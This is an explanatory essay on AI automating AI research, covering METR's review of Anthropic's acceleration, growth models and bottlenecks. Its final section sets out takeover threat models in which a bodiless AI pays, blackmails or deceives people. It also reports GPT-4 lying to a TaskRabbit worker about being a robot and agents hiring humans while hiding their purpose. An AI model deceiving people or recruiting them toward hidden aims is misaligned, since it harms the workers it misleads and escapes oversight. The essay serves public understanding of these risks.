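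The estimate depends a good deal on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. These models make it less plausible that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise kept to its old pace, as one could argue from the released models alone. They are also why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's technical description of Claude Haiku 5.5, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

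METR's overall judgment also drew on evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the speedup were 1.3 times or three times.

METR had not expected to find much acceleration. Each further improvement in AI tends to be harder to find than the last, and progress has relied heavily on growth in computing power. A company would therefore need a remarkable increase in some other input to speed up, as METR explains in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation published by uncutnews.ch. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

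### How firm is the estimate?

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

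That range is so wide partly because capability has no natural unit. Nobody knows whether ten points at the top of a benchmark index represent as much progress as ten points at the bottom, because that depends on how difficult the tasks are relative to one another. If the hardest tasks are assumed to be much further apart in difficulty, recent progress looks faster. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so we can't tell from the data alone whether the true figure is nearer to one or to three.

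Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case a return to a normal pace would look like acceleration. The index includes only tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Models may have improved less at messier work, and METR is less sure how far the doubling applies there.

METR could also have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects on real work.

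Readers can't assess most of this themselves, because Anthropic heavily redacted the report of about 100 pages that METR submitted. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster, which would make the risks worse. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the methods secret, but the public still has to take the size of the effect largely on trust.

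I think there is good evidence that Anthropic has sped up on well-specified tasks, since even the lowest of METR's alternative estimates is a speedup factor above one. The evidence that the pace has doubled is much weaker.

### How much of this is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase as of October 2026. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about how much AI contributed, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

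Even at face value, the 80% doesn't mean that AI doubled the pace of research. Suppose that the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2. AI then accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and without it the pace would now be 1.2:

2 / 1.2 = 1.67

On these figures, Anthropic improves its models about 1.67 times as fast as it would without AI. This calculation assumes that AI contributed nothing before October 2025. AI was already helping somewhat by then, so its full effect is probably a little larger.

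Staff's own estimates are far higher. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with an emoji and little thought. People can also be wrong about their own speed. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. AI tools are much better now, but that doesn't improve people's ability to judge how much time they save.

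Measuring how much code engineers merge avoids relying on self-reports. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code but not its quality.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate what the eightfold increase implies for research as a whole, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output under every standard economic model he used. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

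The Cobb-Douglas formula from the discussion of bottlenecks gives a rough idea of how such an argument works. Suppose that code has a share of 0.4 in research and everything else stays the same:

8^0.4 = 2.3

The result depends heavily on the assumption about quality. If half of the new code is padding, or work that nobody would have bothered with before, the useful amount has risen only fourfold:

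4^0.4 = 1.7

Even a correct estimate of a researcher's productivity would not measure the company's pace, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait a week for computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a fourfold gain, taken literally, would mean that Anthropic would lose nothing by giving up AI if its technical staff could instead do everything four times as fast, including thinking and going to meetings. The essay considers a gain that large very unlikely.

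### What do the companies' own measures show?

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. According to Anthropic's September 2026 post describing the index, that share rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August.

Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extends that line and projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that the research will plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. But the rise covers only six months, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The easiest work to hand over probably went first, so the next quarter of the work may take longer.

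A share of the work is also different from a share of the progress. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast:

1 / 0.74 = 1.35

Most of a doubling would then have to come from elsewhere, such as AI helping people with the other 74%. This fits with Anthropic's staff telling METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. McCandlish likewise summarises METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

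Results on individual tasks are more dramatic. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, while Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The task is ideal for an agent because a timer can check the result within minutes. On Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. This suggests that agents can improve even where instructions are unclear, although all of these tasks are coding. Anthropic published the figures within days of filing to sell shares to the public, and nobody outside the company had audited them.

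OpenAI makes a more limited claim about independence. In September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

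The company's task data suggest that even its intern needs a lot of supervision. Help Net Security reported in September that people had intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. That month, Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, which is hard to reconcile with an intelligence explosion already under way. In OpenAI's later figures, the success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled between March and October, which counts against his reading, at least for tasks of that length. Agents still fail at about two-thirds of them.

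### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic would treat its threshold for automated AI research as crossed if models could replace its researchers, or if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was a plausible cause.

METR's results don't suggest models can replace the researchers. Anthropic has its own test of how well a model could substitute for them. Model 2 scored 62.8% in the company's August 2026 Risk Report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Mythos Preview had scored 54.8%, and the later Mythos 5 only 50.3%. A high score doesn't mean the model could replace that share of the staff.

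The dispute is therefore about whether AI has doubled the pace of research. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. Brinsa recounts that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

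Part of this disagreement may come from different comparisons. According to Benzinga's (2026) account of the August report, Anthropic denied that its research was twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR compared Anthropic's pace with its pace in earlier years. Both could be right. In the calculation above, the pace has doubled since the earlier period, but AI makes it only 1.67 times as fast as it would be without AI. METR's comparison seems closer to the policy's test, which is about the increase over time and requires only that automation be a plausible cause.

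By August, Anthropic had already become less confident in its position, because models were scoring near the maximum on its most concrete tests of AI research tasks and the tests could no longer measure further improvement. In September it still found no sustained doubling, although its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The word "sustained" matters because a company could spend months waiting to see whether a doubling lasts while the models responsible for it are already being used to develop their successors.

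In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true because a warning threshold is only useful if it is reached before the danger becomes serious. Cotra went further and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed.

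In May, METR (2026) had also judged that Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February, didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised the small sample and the framing of the staff survey that Anthropic relied on, and said that the argument left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. The figures published in November make that omission look more serious.

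McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands relative to its policy. By mid-November, Anthropic did not appear to have published the analysis or decided whether the threshold had been met.

### What happened when agents did the research themselves?

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested independence more directly. They gave agents the research questions of two unpublished, human-written papers, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 for model access per paper. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. Another run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar result.

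Two papers are too few to establish a failure rate. Agents that could satisfy the authors half the time would still fail on both papers a quarter of the time. Authors may also prefer the approach they chose themselves, and the models were weaker than those Anthropic was using internally by October. Still, being able to write the code and run the experiments wasn't enough for the agents to produce research that the experts would accept.

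The table sets this result beside the other measures. Each of them answers a different question.

| Measure | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times | METR, from Anthropic's data |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, compared with 2021–2024 | 8 times | Anthropic |
| Anthropic employees' estimate of their own productivity with AI | 12 times | Informal staff polls |
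| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads | 26% in August | Anthropic, with its own models as raters |
| OpenAI research tasks of four to eight hours | 35% success in October | OpenAI |
| Research questions from unpublished papers | 0 of 2 results accepted | Kirgis and colleagues |

These results can all be true, because an assistant can greatly speed up research that it couldn't do alone. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program. With AI, they try far more of these experiments.

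Suppose one research idea in 20 works. Testing each idea takes a researcher two days of programming and another day of planning and interpretation, so she averages one success every 60 days. If an agent cuts the programming to half a day, she averages one every 30 days. This doubles her pace, although she still chooses every idea and judges every result.

Now suppose that an agent does everything itself and needs only half a day per idea, but its judgment is so poor that only one idea in 200 works. It will take 100 days on average to produce a success, longer than the researcher took without any help. A company could run many of these agents at once, but they would use computing power on experiments that a good researcher would skip. In this example, better judgment would help the agent far more than faster programming.

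The example also suggests why AI could improve faster at the tasks in Anthropic's index than at independent research. A model that learns to program faster will do better on the index and save researchers time, even if it is no better at choosing what to study, which is much harder to train for.

People may soon do a smaller share of the work. Anthropic's staff described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training, and METR expects fully autonomous contributions to become more important. METR also saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of them.

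## Would automated AI research produce the abilities that agents still lack?

Even very fast AI research would not give agents the abilities they lack if all it produced was better programmers. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues that it would produce much more, and he expects superintelligence by 2030. Smith (2026) quotes his November 2026 essay at length in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* The argument has roughly four steps:

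1. AI research is checkable enough for AI systems to learn it, as they learned mathematics.
2. Once AI systems do this research as well as the best people, the methods for building AI improve much faster.
3. Better learning methods are general, so a method that researchers find while working on one kind of task also helps with others.
4. The abilities that agents lack today therefore arrive too.

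### Is AI research like mathematics?

Patel's evidence for the first step is AI's recent progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel expects similar progress wherever systems can practise thousands of times and check their answers. Results in AI research can often be checked with a score. For example, a company training a language model can measure the model's loss, which is how badly it predicts text it has never seen.

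Loss is a reliable score, but measuring it takes more computation than checking a proof. Methods that help small models don't always help large ones, so a company may have to train a large model to find out whether a new method works for the largest models. AI systems can still practise on small models, so this is more likely to slow the first step than to block it.

Cindy Wu raised a different objection on X. Someone has to define a metric before an AI system can improve on it, and Wu thinks most of the work of building AGI is turning vague ideas into measures that a system can't game. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, but nobody has an equally good measure of sound judgment about people.

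Patel (2026) replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that researchers can measure general ability quite directly. They can time how long a system takes to master a video game it has never seen, or count the open mathematical problems it solves. They could also train a system only on texts from before 1700 and see how long it takes to work out general relativity.

The video game test comes closest to measuring the ability to learn a new task on the spot, which agents lack. But it also illustrates Wu's concern, because a system trained on ten thousand games might do well on the next one without getting any better at learning an office job. Somebody would have to notice this and design a better test. Models designed useless evaluations for METR, which suggests that people are still hard to replace in this part of research. Wu's objection shows that Patel's first step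 is much better supported for loss than for general ability, though it doesn't show that AI systems can't learn to design better tests.

The third step has better support. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also turned out to be good at predicting other text and generating images. Companies developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and the same methods now help in many other fields. Patel points out that GPT-6 is far better than GPT-3 at practically everything, even though it can't edit his videos. He expects automated research to make that much progress in a single year. However, part of the improvement came from the far greater computing power and data OpenAI had for the later model, which faster research would not automatically supply.

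### How much automation is enough?

Patel's second step assumes that AI systems can do the research without much human help. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra separates three milestones that people tend to merge:

- **Adequacy:** AI systems could make some progress with no people at all, however slowly.
- **Parity:** losing the AI systems would slow progress more than losing the people would.
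- **Supremacy:** progress would be faster without people.

Farming has not reached even the first milestone. Tractors and harvesters have increased yields enormously, but if nobody did any farm work, the harvest would be zero. Computer chess has reached the third milestone, because a human partner can no longer help a chess program win.

Cotra thinks today's agents would probably get stuck within weeks if left to do AI research alone, though she isn't sure. She doesn't expect anyone to notice when agents first become able to do it, since no company would hand over its research to a system that was barely capable. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) reports that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of Anthropic's R&D tasks but completed none autonomously. This fits Cotra's view, but a company that preferred to keep people involved would also have no autonomously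 completed tasks.

Her rough guess is that AI research will reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. She expects the last step to be the fastest because millions of AI researchers would replace the thousands of people who do the work now. Even if she is right about those numbers, progress could be slower than she expects, because further improvements may become harder to find so quickly that the added researchers can't keep up.

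### When does the loop speed up?

Economists have a simple model of this race. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how efficiently it turns computing power into capability. If A doubles, a company can train an equally good model with half as much computing power. Let R be total research effort. Then:

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when effort increases. If λ is 1, twice the effort makes software improve twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

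While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire and equip them. Under full automation, R also rises with A, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones. If R rises in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it. With λ = 1, two values of β give opposite results:

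β = 0.8: 2^(−0.2) = 0.87

β = 1.25: 2^(0.25) = 1.19

Progress accelerates in the first case and slows in the second. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

| β | Fifth doubling | All five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.4 months | 23 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 30 months |
| 1.25 | 12 months | 44 months |

Five doublings make the software 32 times as efficient, so even the slowing case brings a large improvement in under four years. The difference grows later. With β at 0.8, the doublings become so short that an infinite number of them would fit into about 46 months:

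6 / (1 − 0.87) = 46

No real system can grow to infinity by a fixed date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that this would require the time for each round of AI improving AI to rapidly approach zero. If a company needs at least a month to train and test each successor, it gets at most 12 rounds a year, however clever its researchers are. This limit rules out the most extreme scenario, but growth could still be faster than exponential for a long time.

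The model also leaves out delays and losses. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a delay before an improvement helps the next round of research, and allows for only part of each gain surviving the development process. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that such friction will make progress look more linear than exponential.

Another simplification is that A is a single number. Suppose that training depends on two processes, each of which uses 50 units of computing power, and that AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency almost doubles. Further work on the same process can save at most another 0.5 units. AI systems will probably be better at improving some parts of training than others, so rapid progress might end once they have improved the easy parts.

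### How strong is the loop now?

Once research is fully automated, progress in the simple model accelerates if λ/β is greater than one. Eth and Davidson call this ratio the returns to software R&D in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research group Forethought. Based on how much past research effort had improved software, they thought it plausible that the ratio exceeds one for AI. But people did that research, usually while computing power was growing, so the ratio may differ for AI researchers using a fixed number of chips.

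Research today is only partly automated, so better software adds less to research effort than it would under full automation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the current feedback loop between software and research. They asked whether it could produce "self-sustaining acceleration", their term for progress that speeds up without growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs.

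One calculation starts from estimates that AI software became about three times as efficient each year while research effort also roughly tripled. This implies a ratio of about one between growth in efficiency and growth in research effort. The calculation also includes an estimate that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Anthropic adapted for its AECI. To keep the next tripling on schedule, those seven points would have to roughly triple research effort, which requires an increase of about 15% per point.

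To compare this with reality, they took the 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. Evidence from the start of that period did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview. Spread over 16 points, that is 9% per point:

4^(1/16) = 1.09

This is below the threshold even with a fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. Naam used the same model and concluded that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The difference between the two results depends largely on how much AI helps researchers, which nobody has measured well. The loop would need to be less than twice as strong with a fourfold gain, but about seven times as strong with a gain of 1.4 times, the low end of a METR survey of technical workers.

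The threshold also depends on the estimate of growth in software efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who estimates that efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting all stages of development. Using tenfold growth instead of threefold lowers the threshold to between 7% and 8% per point, so a gain of 9% would be enough. But tenfold growth would by itself add about 15 ECI points a year, leaving little of the observed rise for growth in computing power to explain, so threefold fits the other figures better.

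The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI's contribution was rising. In the latest polls, Anthropic's staff reported a productivity gain that had doubled within a few months. If research effort really doubled within five ECI points, that would reach the threshold, but the polls are weak evidence, and making programmers more productive doesn't increase research effort by the same amount. In a note published by METR (2026), two members of Cunningham's group call their calibration very loose and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

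Economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas looked at spending instead. According to Smith's summary, they found that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of progress costs more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. In the simple model, harder-to-find ideas mean that β is above zero, but progress can still accelerate if β is smaller than λ.

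### Would more AI researchers have enough chips?

A company can copy an AI researcher cheaply, but the copies have to share its computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's R&D computing power went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If every idea needs a large experiment, a thousand extra researchers will spend most of their time waiting. They might reduce the wait by choosing better experiments or running smaller ones. Two of the same economists have tried to estimate how far research labour can replace experiments (the elasticity of substitution), but their results were inconclusive.

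Automated researchers need chips to run on, as well as chips for their experiments. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that the agents are valuable, but it also means they increasingly compete with experiments for the same chips.

Some better methods may not work without more computing power at all. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that past progress in AI methods had mostly benefited large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with a formula in which T is training computing power:

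capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T is 100. When A rises from 50 to 100, capability doubles from 5,000 to 10,000. If A then rises to 1,000, capability stays at 10,000 until the company gets more chips. On this formula, automated researchers could discover excellent methods that nobody could yet use.

One explanation for past progress, less worrying from the researchers' point of view, is that companies kept getting more chips and so had good reason to look for methods that worked at large scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, AI systems might find methods that suited the chips companies already had, though nobody knows how many such methods exist.

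The world's AI computing capacity is also still growing, about 3.3-fold a year, and AI companies can use revenue from better models to buy more of it. Researchers would therefore have many more chips by the end of an acceleration that lasted several years, but not one that lasted a few weeks, because even an excellent researcher can't build a data centre that quickly. Local opposition can slow construction further. At least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

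### What do a million copies add?

Even with enough chips, a million copies of a researcher may not discover a million times as much. Eth and Davidson, however, assume in their illustrative model that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. According to Naam, Alan Chan and colleagues assume a larger effect in their 2026 model, in which doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast.

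Naam's figures from OpenAI look very different. The company used 124 times as many tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, for each researcher, but it ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If output rises as a power of input, the exponent is about 0.1:

124^0.1 = 1.6

With an exponent of 0.1, doubling output takes 1,024 times as much input. In the growth model, λ = 0.1 and β = 0.8 would make each doubling of software take 1.62 times as long as the last. With the same β but λ = 1, the doublings sped up.

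But the number of experiments is a poor measure of discovery. The extra tokens may have gone into better code, more careful analysis or experiments that were more useful, and a shortage of chips could have limited their number. The figures show that more AI activity can produce disappointingly little of one important output, but they don't give the value of λ for fully automated research.

Naam also reviews experiments in which groups of agents worked on hard problems. He finds that the best evidence suggests logarithmic gains or worse from larger teams, which means that going from 100 agents to 1,000 helps at most as much as going from 10 to 100. He accepts that many agents can solve many separate problems quickly, but doubts that they produce the conceptual breakthroughs a self-sustaining loop might need.

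One counterexample is the Millennium Prize problem, where OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once and succeeded at something very hard. But we don't know how 100 agents would have done with more time, so we can't tell how much of the success came from the number of agents rather than the underlying model. Mathematical work may also be easier to divide than AI research, since agents can try different approaches to a proof without competing for resources to run experiments.

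### Acceleration towards which abilities?

Patel's last step requires more than faster AI research. AI systems could speed up AI research by getting better at it, while their ability to handle clients or run an organisation improves no faster than before.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI software, from broad capabilities, which affect the wider economy. AI can keep speeding up AI research through narrow capabilities alone. Broad capabilities also improve as long as better software keeps helping them, but it may help less when they depend on data the researchers don't have. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, and expect to see it in easily checked work such as software, games and mathematics.

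Wu's objection covered data as well as metrics. She accused Patel of assuming that AI will simply automate the supply of data. Patel answered with a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They examined the datasets and model designs that researchers had published between 2019 and 2026 for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and the data had improved mainly because people found better ways to filter it and to generate synthetic examples. An AI researcher could do this without being an expert in medicine or law.

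Better filtering can supply knowledge that is already somewhere on the internet. A filter can find the best explanation of contract law among a million bad ones, but it can't find a record of how a manager kept a difficult client for three years if nobody wrote one. Synthetic data can fill that gap only if the system that generates it can already predict roughly how clients behave, or can check its guesses against real clients.

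A better learning method could make the gap matter much less. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, without studying millions of recorded journeys. Cotra expects automated research to produce AI systems that learn new skills from orders of magnitude less data than current ones. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the same hope, in which AI researchers find a learning method as efficient as a person's, apply it mostly to synthetic data, and need only a little real experience to confirm that it works.

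This is the most convincing way for the fourth step to succeed. Researchers can measure how much data a system needs, so AI researchers would have a score to improve, and one improvement would help with many skills at once. The main doubt is whether they can find the method. According to Transformer, this will probably take new paradigms, and Naam's evidence suggests that extra copies of an AI researcher help least when a problem calls for a new idea. But if one group finds such a method by luck, every later copy can use it.

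In June 2025 Patel called continual learning, the ability to learn on the job, "a huge bottleneck" and gave it as a reason to think AGI was not close. He still thinks the lack of it limits today's systems, but he now expects automated research to solve the problem. A research team can develop and test a method for continual learning in a data centre, but the system would still have to spend time in the job, because it can't learn an employer's habits and unwritten rules anywhere else.

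The table gives a rough judgment of how far research alone could supply four abilities that agents lack.

| Ability | Where a system could practise | What research alone could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Operating 3D design software | On the program itself, as often as it likes | Nearly everything |
| Remembering and using what a user teaches it | In simulated jobs, and then with real users | The learning method, but not the user's knowledge |
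| Choosing research projects | On short projects with quick results, and slowly on long ones | Much of the skill for short projects |
| Running a company for years | In simulations, and then with real staff and customers | General knowledge, with uncertain value in practice |

An AI system can't easily avoid waiting for slow results by thinking faster. If each decision takes six months to succeed or fail, and the system has to learn from one result before it makes the next decision, ten rounds will take five years. Deploying many copies can speed up learning in another way. A hundred thousand copies that each work for one day collect about 274 years of experience, and a company could use all of it to train the next model. But none of those copies would see results that take more than a day to appear. Pooled experience would therefore help most with common problems that arise quickly, and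 least with plans whose mistakes take a long time to appear.

The need for experience doesn't make automated research safe. A company that wants to sell its agents widely will try to get them into as many workplaces as it can, and may collect the necessary data that way. But the broad abilities would then depend on customers using the agents and agreeing to share data. A takeover that had to wait for those abilities would be slower and easier to notice than one that needed only research inside a data centre.

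### What if the loop fizzles out?

A loop can fail to sustain itself and still produce a dangerous amount of progress. Suppose software efficiency has been doubling every six months, and automation suddenly makes research four times as fast. The next doubling takes a month and a half. If β is 1.25 and λ is 1, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last. After eight doublings, the software is 256 times as efficient and the pace is back to one doubling every six months. This takes about two years, instead of four at the old pace.

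A fourfold jump may be too large. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster an 8% chance, that growth in effective compute (computing power combined with software efficiency) would triple by 2029. Both forecasts came before METR found that Anthropic had probably doubled its pace on well-specified tasks.

Smith doubts that the debate about an intelligence explosion should be so central to AI safety. In his introduction to Naam's essay, he wrote that AI will probably soon be strongly superhuman in most or all respects even without one. The evidence on data doesn't support a forecast that strong, but a weaker one would still support his point, because developers and governments have to prepare for the systems that arrive whether or not an explosion produced them.

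A narrow acceleration could itself be dangerous. It would mostly improve software skill, including the ability to find flaws in other people's programs, so the direct version of the argument would get stronger even if Patel's last step failed.

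## How could a system without a body get physical work done?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that lacking a body would be a minor obstacle for an AI agent that is extremely good at software. Many people find the lack of a body reassuring, because it seems that somebody could always refuse to do what a computer asks. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, explain their view in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page on the book's website.

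Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system on the internet can do anything a remote worker or a hacker can do. It can pay people, blackmail them, trick them or ask them for help. They compare this to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. The system could also take over robots, which they think are held back more by software than by hardware. A superintelligent system might not need robots, only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

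Crime bosses who run their gangs from prison show that messages can be enough to get physical work done. But an imprisoned boss usually recruited his gang before his arrest, and its members obey partly because they have seen what happens to people who don't. An AI agent would start without a gang or a reputation, so it would have to find helpers some other way.

### Paying people

The simplest way is to pay people to do the work. An agent needs money, clear written instructions and a way to check that the work was done. It could steal the money, receive a budget from its owner, or perhaps earn some by running a small business.

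RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets agents find and hire people through software. More than 500,000 people from over 100 countries have registered, according to the site's own count, which Heise's *Rent a human* repeats. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 jobs publicly visible on 20 February, which paid a median of $25 per worker.

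About a third of the jobs (32.7%) came through channels meant for software. A person can use those channels too, and an agent working through an ordinary web browser would have looked like a person, so the true share of jobs that AI systems decided to post could be lower or higher.

Finding willing workers was easy, since the jobs attracted 50,953 applications. But only 37 jobs were marked as completed, and 35 of those had no record of a worker filling them. One of the two researchers did a job that involved following an Instagram page and sent proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. A reporter for Ars Technica also earned nothing, according to *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman and didn't make a single cent*. These results show that people will apply to work for an agent, but they provide little evidence about whether agents can manage workers.

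Workers can refuse a job, but they may not know that an AI posted it or what it is for. The site labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 jobs, including every job that came through the software channels, and workers see only their own task. The platform is better placed to notice a problem. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules that flagged 52 jobs for problems such as fraudulent accounts and impersonation, with one false positive, but they found no such screening on the site. Payment companies and the police can also trace payments. An openly criminal job would presumably attract fewer applicants and cost far more than $25, so an agent with a harmful plan has a reason to hide its purpose.

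### Persuading and deceiving people

In the best-known early case of an AI system deceiving a worker, during tests in 2023, GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. The model was able to tell a useful lie, but it didn't carry out the scheme alone. *The TaskRabbit example*, by ARC Evals, the group that ran the test and later became METR, explains that staff helped the model when it got stuck on apparently trivial problems.

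Yudkowsky and Soares add that AI-written text once brought hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that didn't exist, and that users protested in large numbers when OpenAI switched off a model they liked. Neither case was an attempt by an AI to recruit people, and the people involved were doing something they already wanted to do. Getting someone to do a risky favour is much harder.

Controlled experiments give better evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four of them, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with either a person or an AI model. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants weren't told which they were talking to. A control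 group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

The human persuaders had strong incentives, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best in most groups. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In the table, a human group's effect is how many points it moved people compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
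|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have said in their place. Their row compares them only with the AI in their own experiment, where the AI did slightly better than its overall average.

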